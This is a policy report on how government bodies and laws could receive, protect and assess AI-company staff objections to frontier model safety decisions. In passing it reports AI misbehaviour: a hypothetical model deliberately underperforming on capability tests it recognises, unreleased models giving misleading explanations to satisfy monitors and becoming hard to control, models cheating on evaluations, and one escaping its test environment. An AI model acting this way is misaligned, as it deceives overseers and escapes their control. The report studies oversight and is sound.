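# Government expert review of AI companies' safety decisions: receiving, judging and answering objections from staff

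## What outside review of a safety decision is, and which bodies could do it

In a government expert review of an AI safety decision, specialists who work for the state examine an AI company's judgement that a model is safe enough to go ahead with. Such reviews concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The best known include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Each company decides for itself whether a model is safe enough, and some of its own researchers may think it has decided wrongly. A review body, meaning the government organisation that examines the decision or an objection to it, would let those researchers take the disagreement outside their chain of command. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing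 centre (CAISI) and the EU AI Office could plausibly do this, although their governments founded them mainly for other purposes.

A safety decision is a company's choice, given the risks, about whether to train, use internally or release a model, or to continue a line of research. Choices about training and research come first. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. When a company decides whether to train a model, nobody can test it because it does not exist yet, so anyone who objects has to argue from earlier models and from theory.

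Internal use means running a model inside the company, for example to do AI research, before or without public release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks a model carries out by itself over many steps), and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It also said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to release. Product announcements are therefore a poor measure of how many safety decisions a developer makes.

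Release makes a model available to customers or the public, all at once or in stages. It is the decision that outsiders notice, and most outside testing takes place shortly before it.

### How a company makes the decision

A safety decision usually starts from a safety framework, a company's written policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to assess their models' risks at every stage and to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. In outline, staff test a model for the capabilities that the framework names, such as skill at cyberattacks, compare the results with the thresholds, and judge whether the planned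 safeguards are strong enough. Senior leaders then approve the next step, delay it or attach conditions, and a committee of the board may oversee them.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its framework, Axios reported. OpenAI was rewriting that framework at the time, since most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. At the start of September, it announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It would still release the model broadly, but at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had written the threshold, decided whether Astra had reached it, and chosen the precaution. A researcher on the staff could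 have disagreed at any of those points, for instance by arguing that restricting access to trusted testers is a weak safeguard for a critical capability.

Such a researcher has several places to object inside the company. In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told Computer Weekly that staff could raise concerns with their managers, at leadership office hours, in question-and-answer sessions with the board or through an anonymous integrity hotline. The spokesperson also mentioned a Safety and Security Committee run by board members and the company's safety leaders. OpenAI published a fuller Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, reviewed the policy and wrote in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that the ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It added that the policy does not make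 clear how independent the people who handle concerns are from the legal department, human resources and the executives. Even so, by AIWI's account, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy in full by January 2026.

These channels have an advantage over writing to a government office because they reach people with the power to change a decision, but those people are often the ones who made it.

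### Technical objections and reports of lawbreaking

A technical objection is an expert's reasoned claim that a safety decision is dangerous, whether or not the company has broken any law. It is largely a forecast about what a model can do or how it will behave, and competent people who look at the same test results may disagree about it. A report of lawbreaking needs a different kind of reader, an investigator who looks for facts about what happened and compares them with a rule.

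Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave the standard example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They pointed out that a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy may clearly create a risk without breaking any existing law. Many whistleblower protections apply only to reports of illegal acts, so an employee who raised the alarm about such a release might not be protected. They suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, modeled on the "good faith" reporting of security flaws in software.

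California has since narrowed this gap. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each company writes its own framework, and a release can comply with it and still be dangerous. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. The model scores below that threshold in tests, and the company's leaders approve the release. One researcher believes that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately performed below its ability. An inspector who checks the company's conduct against its policy will find nothing wrong, because nobody has falsified a result or skipped a step. If the researcher is right, the company is about to release a model more dangerous than its own rules allow.

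Laws that protect people who warn of danger, as well as those who report crimes, help only in part. A US statute on government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government-led project to build very advanced AI might work, describes that wording as promising but hard to satisfy. The nature and timing of AI risks are difficult to establish in advance, and experts disagree widely about them. A researcher with a serious but contested argument might be unable to prove that a danger is "specific" until the harm has occurred.

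### What employees can see

A review body that relied only on outside testing would miss much of the evidence. Outside researchers often get a single access point to a model, which they share with other testers, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The access point limits how many queries they can send, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models also increasingly cheat on tests and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. Companies can restrict the access of the independent firms they work with, or skip their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Employees work with the unreleased models every day and may know which tests a model failed before it passed, and which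 results a colleague thought too weak to rely on.

Current and former employees made this argument publicly in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. The letter followed a scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise the company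 risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to make that promise, which according to AIWI put about 85 per cent of his family's net worth at risk. OpenAI later said that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
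- to set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise";
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

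The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. The second commitment comes closest to outside review, since it adds an expert organisation to the usual board and regulator. The signatories did not say what that organisation should do with a concern, or ask that anyone examine the concern or reply to it.

More than two years later, on 24 November 2026, Axios reported on a wider dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described unreleased models that had concealed how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, the systems had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Daily Sabah's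 *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds a concern about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to game them. Staff disagreed about whether to release the models, whether to keep future ones for internal use only, and whether to go on training new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that some also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared that they would put profit first.

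An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen unnamed sources cannot settle whether any given model is dangerous or show what most of their colleagues think. The report is much better evidence that the disagreement exists, because neither spokesperson disputed it in the replies that IBTimes UK quotes. It also describes the kind of case in which a reviewer would most need to hear from staff. If a model's explanations mislead its monitors, the official test report that an outsider reads may be wrong as a result, but people who watched the model in use can compare the report with what they saw.

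### The three candidate bodies

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier in 2023. It opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The department also outlined future processes for academics and the public to report harms from deployed systems, and for companies to disclose information about their own systems. Neither would obviously suit an employee who objects to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the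 department, but it now tests leading models before release. Its relations with AI companies also give it privileged access to how they develop models and let it "support their safety-related decisions". It therefore already advises on decisions of this sort, at the companies' invitation.

The American body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. President Biden's executive order on AI created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* noted. An executive order of September 2026 then required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that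 change'*, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI is not a regulator either. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates their models, helps write voluntary standards and is industry's main contact in the federal government. Its staff have recently begun to answer informally to the White House as well. It is instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An objection that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon easily fits that remit, but an objection that a model is deceiving its monitors might fit only after somebody had demonstrated the harm.

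With both institutes, the company makes the final decision. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized this in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, arguing that government testers could not fully verify that a model was safe to release and that the company had no obligation to listen to them.

The EU AI Office is a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created it, with effect from 21 February 2024. It is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy and exercises the Commission's powers. Its founding tasks include investigating possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, "including by collecting complaints and alerts". Neither AISI nor CAISI lists this among its functions. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According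 to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The office first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable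 models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so an employee's technical objection that a release is dangerous may also be a report of lawbreaking. The office still has to decide whether the employee is right about the danger.

Any of these bodies would have to take four steps to deal with an objection. It must first receive the objection through a channel that an employee can find and dares to use, then hear evidence from both the employee and the company. It must then judge whether the decision is dangerous and respond, either with advice the company may lawfully disregard or with an order it must obey.

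## How an objection reaches the government, and what protects the person who makes it

Of the three candidate bodies, only the EU AI Office is known to run a reporting channel designed for people who work at AI companies. California protects some researchers who write to its attorney general, British workers rely on a general employment law, and the relevant US federal provisions are still bills. Legislators wrote these rules mostly with lawbreaking and accidents in mind, so the rules are often a poor fit for a technical objection to a planned release. The researcher from the earlier example, who believes that a model hid its ability during tests and that the company is about to release it, is a useful test case for each channel.

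### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission opened the tool at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models may use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The office's staff can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, and the Commission states that reporters can answer them and follow the progress of their report without giving a name. That exchange is especially useful for a technical objection, because a reviewer will nearly always need to ask which tests the person saw and how they interpreted them.

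The office has committed to confirming receipt within seven working days and telling the reporter within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers. It has also committed to giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done. This feedback need not include a judgement on whether the model is dangerous. If a company plans to release a model within a week, the feedback will not be due until long after the release.

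The tool takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, so our researcher would have to argue that the company had neglected its duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. That argument is feasible for a model about to go on sale in Europe but harder for a training run or a model kept for internal use, because the act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market.

At first, confidentiality was the reporter's main safeguard. Pingen reported that the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, would cover reports of AI Act breaches only from 2 August 2026. The directive bans dismissal, demotion and other reprisals against people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. In court, once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason.

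However, the directive works through the employment laws of EU member states, and the best-known frontier developers do most of their research in the United States and Britain. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but if the company fires them for it, European law will probably not get them their job back.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies in California, where many of those researchers work. Since January 2026, its employment provisions have protected "covered employees", staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition clearly includes a safety evaluator, but it may not include a product engineer who happens to see an alarming log.

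A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a violation of the law, so a technical objection can qualify.

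*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the high threshold for that ground, because a "catastrophic" risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If our researcher thinks the model is concealing an ability to attack power grids, the report probably meets that test. If a colleague expects the same model to help fraudsters empty a few thousand bank accounts, that report probably wouldn't qualify, however good the evidence, unless the release also broke one of SB 53's rules.

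SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, send the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation, and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not require the attorney general to examine an objection or reply to it. A Californian safety researcher can therefore expect regular replies from the company that made the disputed decision, but may get no reply from the state.

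### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers who report many kinds of concern, but it is much less helpful to those who want to report to AISI. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows one of several kinds of failure. One is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". That wording includes likely future harm, so it can cover a forecast about an unreleased model, and the worker need not identify a crime.

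The conditions for protection become stricter as the information travels further from the employer. Workers who tell their employer or a lawyer face the fewest. They face more if they tell a "prescribed person", an outside body that ministers name in an official list, such as the Health and Safety Executive or the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The list also gives the subjects on which each body may hear disclosures. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the body's listed subjects and that the information is substantially true.

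AISI was not on the list of prescribed persons in 2025. Unless ministers have added it since, a researcher at a London laboratory who takes an objection there must meet the general conditions for wider disclosure, which also apply to someone who goes to a newspaper. In most cases, the worker must already have raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or must reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. The conditions are easier to meet for "exceptionally serious" failures, but an employment tribunal decides afterwards whether a failure was serious enough. A tribunal would probably treat a disclosure to a government institute more favourably than one to the press. Even so, the researcher would be taking a legal risk that someone reporting a danger at a nuclear plant to its regulator does not face.

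Ministers could add AISI to the list by amending an order, without a new act of Parliament. This would better protect people who write to AISI, though it would not oblige AISI to investigate what they report. It might also strain AISI's relations with companies, because AISI needs their consent to access their models and they would know that their staff had been officially invited to complain to it.

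### The FRONTIER Act's two reporting routes

The United States has no comparable federal channel for AI, but a bill before the House of Representatives would create one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Section 4(g) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set up two confidential reporting mechanisms within 180 days of enactment.

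One is for "critical safety incidents". Developers and members of the public could both use it, so an employee could presumably report as a private citizen. The report has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), alters them or takes a copy;
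- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- people lose control of the model;
- the model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

All four describe events that have already happened. An objection to a planned release is a prediction, so it has no incident date to enter on the form. A researcher who believes the safeguards on next month's model are too weak would have nothing to report here until the safeguards failed.

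Our researcher has a better case because the suspected deception happened on a particular day, in an ordinary capability test rather than one designed to provoke deception. The researcher would still have to argue in the report that a model subverts its developer's "controls or monitoring" when it deliberately does badly in a test, and that the episode demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. Those points are probably what the researcher's colleagues disagree about. The unreleased models described in November's press reports, which allegedly gave misleading explanations to satisfy their monitors, would fit the definition more easily.

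The other mechanism is for reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from models that a company only uses internally. A report can warn of future harm without any incident having occurred, so the mechanism suits a technical objection almost exactly. But only a large frontier developer may submit one. Such a company must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use every three months, unless it agrees another schedule with the Under Secretary. If its researchers disagree about those risks, the government will learn this by this route only if the company decides to mention it.

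The bill also treats reports differently according to who sends them. The Under Secretary "shall review" every report from a developer and "may review" reports from the public. If a company reports an incident as minor and one of its engineers reports it as grave, the Under Secretary must review the company's report but may ignore the engineer's. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had occurred, so an employee's report would be most valuable when the company had not reported the incident, but even then no official would have to read it. The bill sets no deadline for reviewing either kind of report and does not require anyone to answer the sender.

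Employees might also reach the government through an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the government would license. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to their staff and records. If new information undermined an earlier finding that a company was controlling its risks adequately, the IVO would have seven days to send the Under Secretary a supplemental report. An employee who gave the IVO such information could therefore change an official assessment, or prompt a stop order if the danger were imminent. However, the bill does not create a way for staff to contact the IVO on their own initiative.

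The bill also doesn't protect employees from retaliation for using the public mechanism or speaking to an assessor. An earlier version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, had some protection. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it in June 2026. Section 113 would have banned retaliation against employees and independent contractors for lawfully reporting violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Workers who suffered retaliation could have gotten their jobs back, along with double back pay, interest, compensation and legal costs.

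The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The clause may be missing from the FRONTIER Act because that bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and other committees usually handle employment law. Restoring the clause would not be enough to protect someone who raises a technical objection, because it covered only reports of violations.

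The bill may change or fail to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting, so its drafters could include predicted incidents as well as those that have happened. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

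The result matters particularly to researchers in California. The July text would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive, since it concerns disclosures by employees. But if the state could no longer enforce the act's transparency rules, the right to report violations of them would be much less useful. According to Politico, Trahan's version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law.

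### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A separate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill much of the gap in employee protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies.

Workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", broadly a weakness that might let outsiders steal the technology, or an "AI violation". Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the second term includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger that AI may pose to the public, so it covers more than crime. Workers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, only that they raised the matter in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection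 Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The need for such a law is clearest when a warning comes before the harm. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body beforehand, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person, although New York's law covers more than reports of illegality.

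The bill's test is whether the danger is "substantial and specific", the same wording as in the law on government contractors. Sayidali and colleagues are optimistic that warnings about AI can meet it, because federal employees have worked under the same wording for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how bad it would be. Technical objections about frontier models are usually strong on severity and weak on likelihood and timing. A researcher who can name a model, a test result and a release date has a reasonable chance of meeting the standard. Someone who argues from theory that the next training run is too dangerous has a much weaker claim, though the harm they fear may be greater.

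Employees could report to a supervisor, to someone else in the company with authority to investigate, or to the government. The bill text that the US Congress published in 2025 lists "the appropriate regulatory official" among the protected recipients, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, adds Congress and the Justice Department. CAISSI might not count, since it is not a regulator. An objector who wanted expert attention as well as protection might have to write to a member of Congress and ask them to forward the letter to CAISSI.

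A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide the case within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. Legal 500 adds that workers would have six years to bring a claim and that the bill offers no financial reward. The bill would not require the official who received a report to examine it.

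The bill has broad support but was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the responsible Senate committee in favour of the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress has to pass each year. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects.

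### What staff may hand over

Protection against dismissal does not determine which documents an employee may give to a reviewer. Almost everyone at a frontier developer has signed a confidentiality agreement. Under OpenAI's former exit terms, people who defied the company's demand for silence could lose a lot of money.

Several laws override these contracts. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from telling it about possible securities violations. Each law overrides a contract only for the disclosures it protects. If a tribunal decides that a British researcher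 acted unreasonably in going to AISI, the researcher loses the protection and may also be sued for breach of contract.

Trade secrets are a particular problem for technical objections, because the evidence may include test results, training methods or descriptions of safeguards that a company can plausibly call secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who thinks a release is lawful but dangerous may therefore have no immunity for disclosing the evidence that makes the objection convincing. Laws that turn safety promises into legal duties help, because an employee can then more often point to a suspected violation.

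The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave some of this uncertainty in place. It would protect a worker from retaliation for "any lawful act" done in providing information. A company could argue that copying thousands of files before reporting was unlawful and that it dismissed the worker for the copying, so an employee would be safer describing a document than taking it.

Classified information has stricter rules. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, may draw on secrets that the government supplied. In the United States, passing such material to a person without the right clearance can be a crime, even if that person works for another government department. The EU directive does not change national rules on classified information. To hear an objection based on such tests, a review body needs cleared staff and a secure channel rather than an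 ordinary web form.

A sensible answer to all three limits is for the employee to direct the reviewer to the record instead of supplying it. The employee identifies the test and its date, says where the company keeps the record and explains what to look for. The reviewer then gets the record from the company. This works well for the EU AI Office, which can demand documents. AISI and CAISSI can only ask, and the company may be able to work out who complained from a request for one obscure log. Both bodies could reduce that risk by routinely asking for whole categories of records, so that no single request attracts attention.

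### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

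The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluation group, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

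Their public statements do not establish who is right. An employee can have a genuine safety reason for talking to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy selectively. Anyone judging the dispute would need the messages and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before.

The case does show how exposed employees are when they talk to private evaluators. METR is not among the recipients that SB 53 names, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also focuses on disclosures to officials and company insiders. A researcher may therefore have better legal protection when reporting a model's behaviour to a prosecutor, who cannot easily judge the claim, than to an evaluator, who can. When a company has invited the evaluator in, its staff can share whatever the company has approved, but they may not learn that something was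 off limits until after they have shared it.

Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to licensed assessors. Companies could also specify in their agreements with evaluators what employees may tell the evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those terms.

Retaliation is hard to prove even when the law protects reports to the recipient. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true, and her former colleagues may conclude that objecting would put their jobs at risk. The EU directive requires the employer to prove the motive for a dismissal, which gives a worker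 in that position a much better chance.

### Evidence from 30 earlier whistleblowers

Most of the evidence about how whistleblowers behave, and what happens to them, comes from outside the AI industry. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic studies to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. Many of their results are ranges because information was missing. The lower figure applies if none of the unclear cases had the feature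 in question, and the upper figure applies if all of them did.

At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Half first reported internally, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider, which suggests that people often turn to outside bodies after they are disappointed with an internal channel. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half.

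The main deterrents were fear of retaliation (43 to 83 per cent of cases), social pressure (47 to 77 per cent) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40 to 83 per cent). Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All had it at first, but two later lost it.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, mostly American and made up of famous people whose reports had some effect. People who complained without effect or decided to keep quiet would not appear on the lists. Fame probably distorts some of the figures. Anonymous sources are less likely to become well known, so the low demand for anonymity in the sample may be a poor guide to what ordinary employees want. Retaliation may also be more common in the sample than elsewhere, since a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous.

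The cases in the study also differ from a technical dispute about AI. The most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample were fraud and safety violations. In 80 per cent of cases the wrongdoing was already under way, and at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers knew its general nature and extent. Our researcher, by contrast, has an interpretation of test results that good colleagues reject. The study is therefore a better guide to how organisations treat people who report them than to how many technical objections a review body would receive, or how many would be correct.

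Some of the ten recommendations suit technical objections better than others. Beri and Baker propose paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, like the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, but there is no penalty to share when a dangerous release is legal. Anonymous submission and strong cybersecurity work as well for a technical objection as for a report of fraud. So does an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. It could tell our researcher which channel fits the objection and which documents to leave on the company's servers.

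They also want the office to have enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to sift them. An AI review body would hear from a handful of companies and might receive only a few dozen objections a year, but each could take specialists weeks to examine. Beri and Baker also found doubts about follow-up, which are a reason to promise a reply as well as protection.

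## How a regulator hears a technical disagreement: the nuclear example

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants. It publishes its procedures for handling safety objections, its yearly caseload and some of the objections themselves, so it is the best-documented model for an AI review body. (The government's nuclear weapons sites have a different overseer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise.)

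The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs two separate systems. Its allegation program takes concerns from people outside the agency, mainly workers at nuclear plants. Its Differing Views Program handles objections from the NRC's own staff and contractors to positions the NRC has taken or is about to take. An AI researcher who writes to a government body is an outsider, like the plant worker, but the researcher's argument will usually look more like a dispute between an NRC engineer and a manager. An AI review body would therefore need parts of both systems.

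### The allegation program, from receipt to closing letter

The NRC defines an allegation as a "declaration, statement, or assertion of impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates, before anyone has established whether the claim is true. Because the definition includes inadequacy, a worker can report a weak repair without naming a rule that it breaks. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the agency's directive on the subject, a case goes through these steps:

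1. An NRC employee receives the concern and passes it to an allegation coordinator, who logs it in a tracking database. The NRC confirms receipt to the worker.
2. Staff assess how serious the concern is. If it involves an "overriding safety issue", they must respond immediately.
3. An Allegation Review Board, made up of NRC staff, decides how to examine it. The options include a technical review, an inspection, questions to the plant's operator and, where somebody may have broken the rules deliberately, a formal investigation.
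4. Managers tell the plant's resident inspectors, NRC employees stationed at the site, about open allegations there.
5. The NRC sends the worker status letters while the case is open and a closing letter with its conclusions. The worker can reply if the answer seems wrong.

The NRC aims to finish "as promptly as resources allow" and before any licensing decision that the concern might affect, but some cases take a long time. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists at least two allegations about the Clinton plant in Illinois that were received in 2024 or earlier and were still open in June 2026.

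When workers complain of retaliation, the NRC can investigate the employer or offer mediation, but workers who want a personal remedy, such as their job back, have to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days.

### Sending a concern back to the plant

The NRC's policy is to ask the operator for information about an allegation "whenever possible and appropriate", and always when the safety issue is urgent. The operator has the maintenance records and the people who know the equipment, and it can act the same day if the worker is right.

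However, the operator may also have caused the problem. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the practice in a letter to the NRC. It argued that someone who goes to a federal agency has probably already tried the company or fears retaliation from it, and that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management. It added that the NRC should use its own power to compel testimony and documents, which a company's internal investigators lack. POGO is an advocacy group and its letter is old, but the conflict of interest it describes does not depend on which version of the policy is in force.

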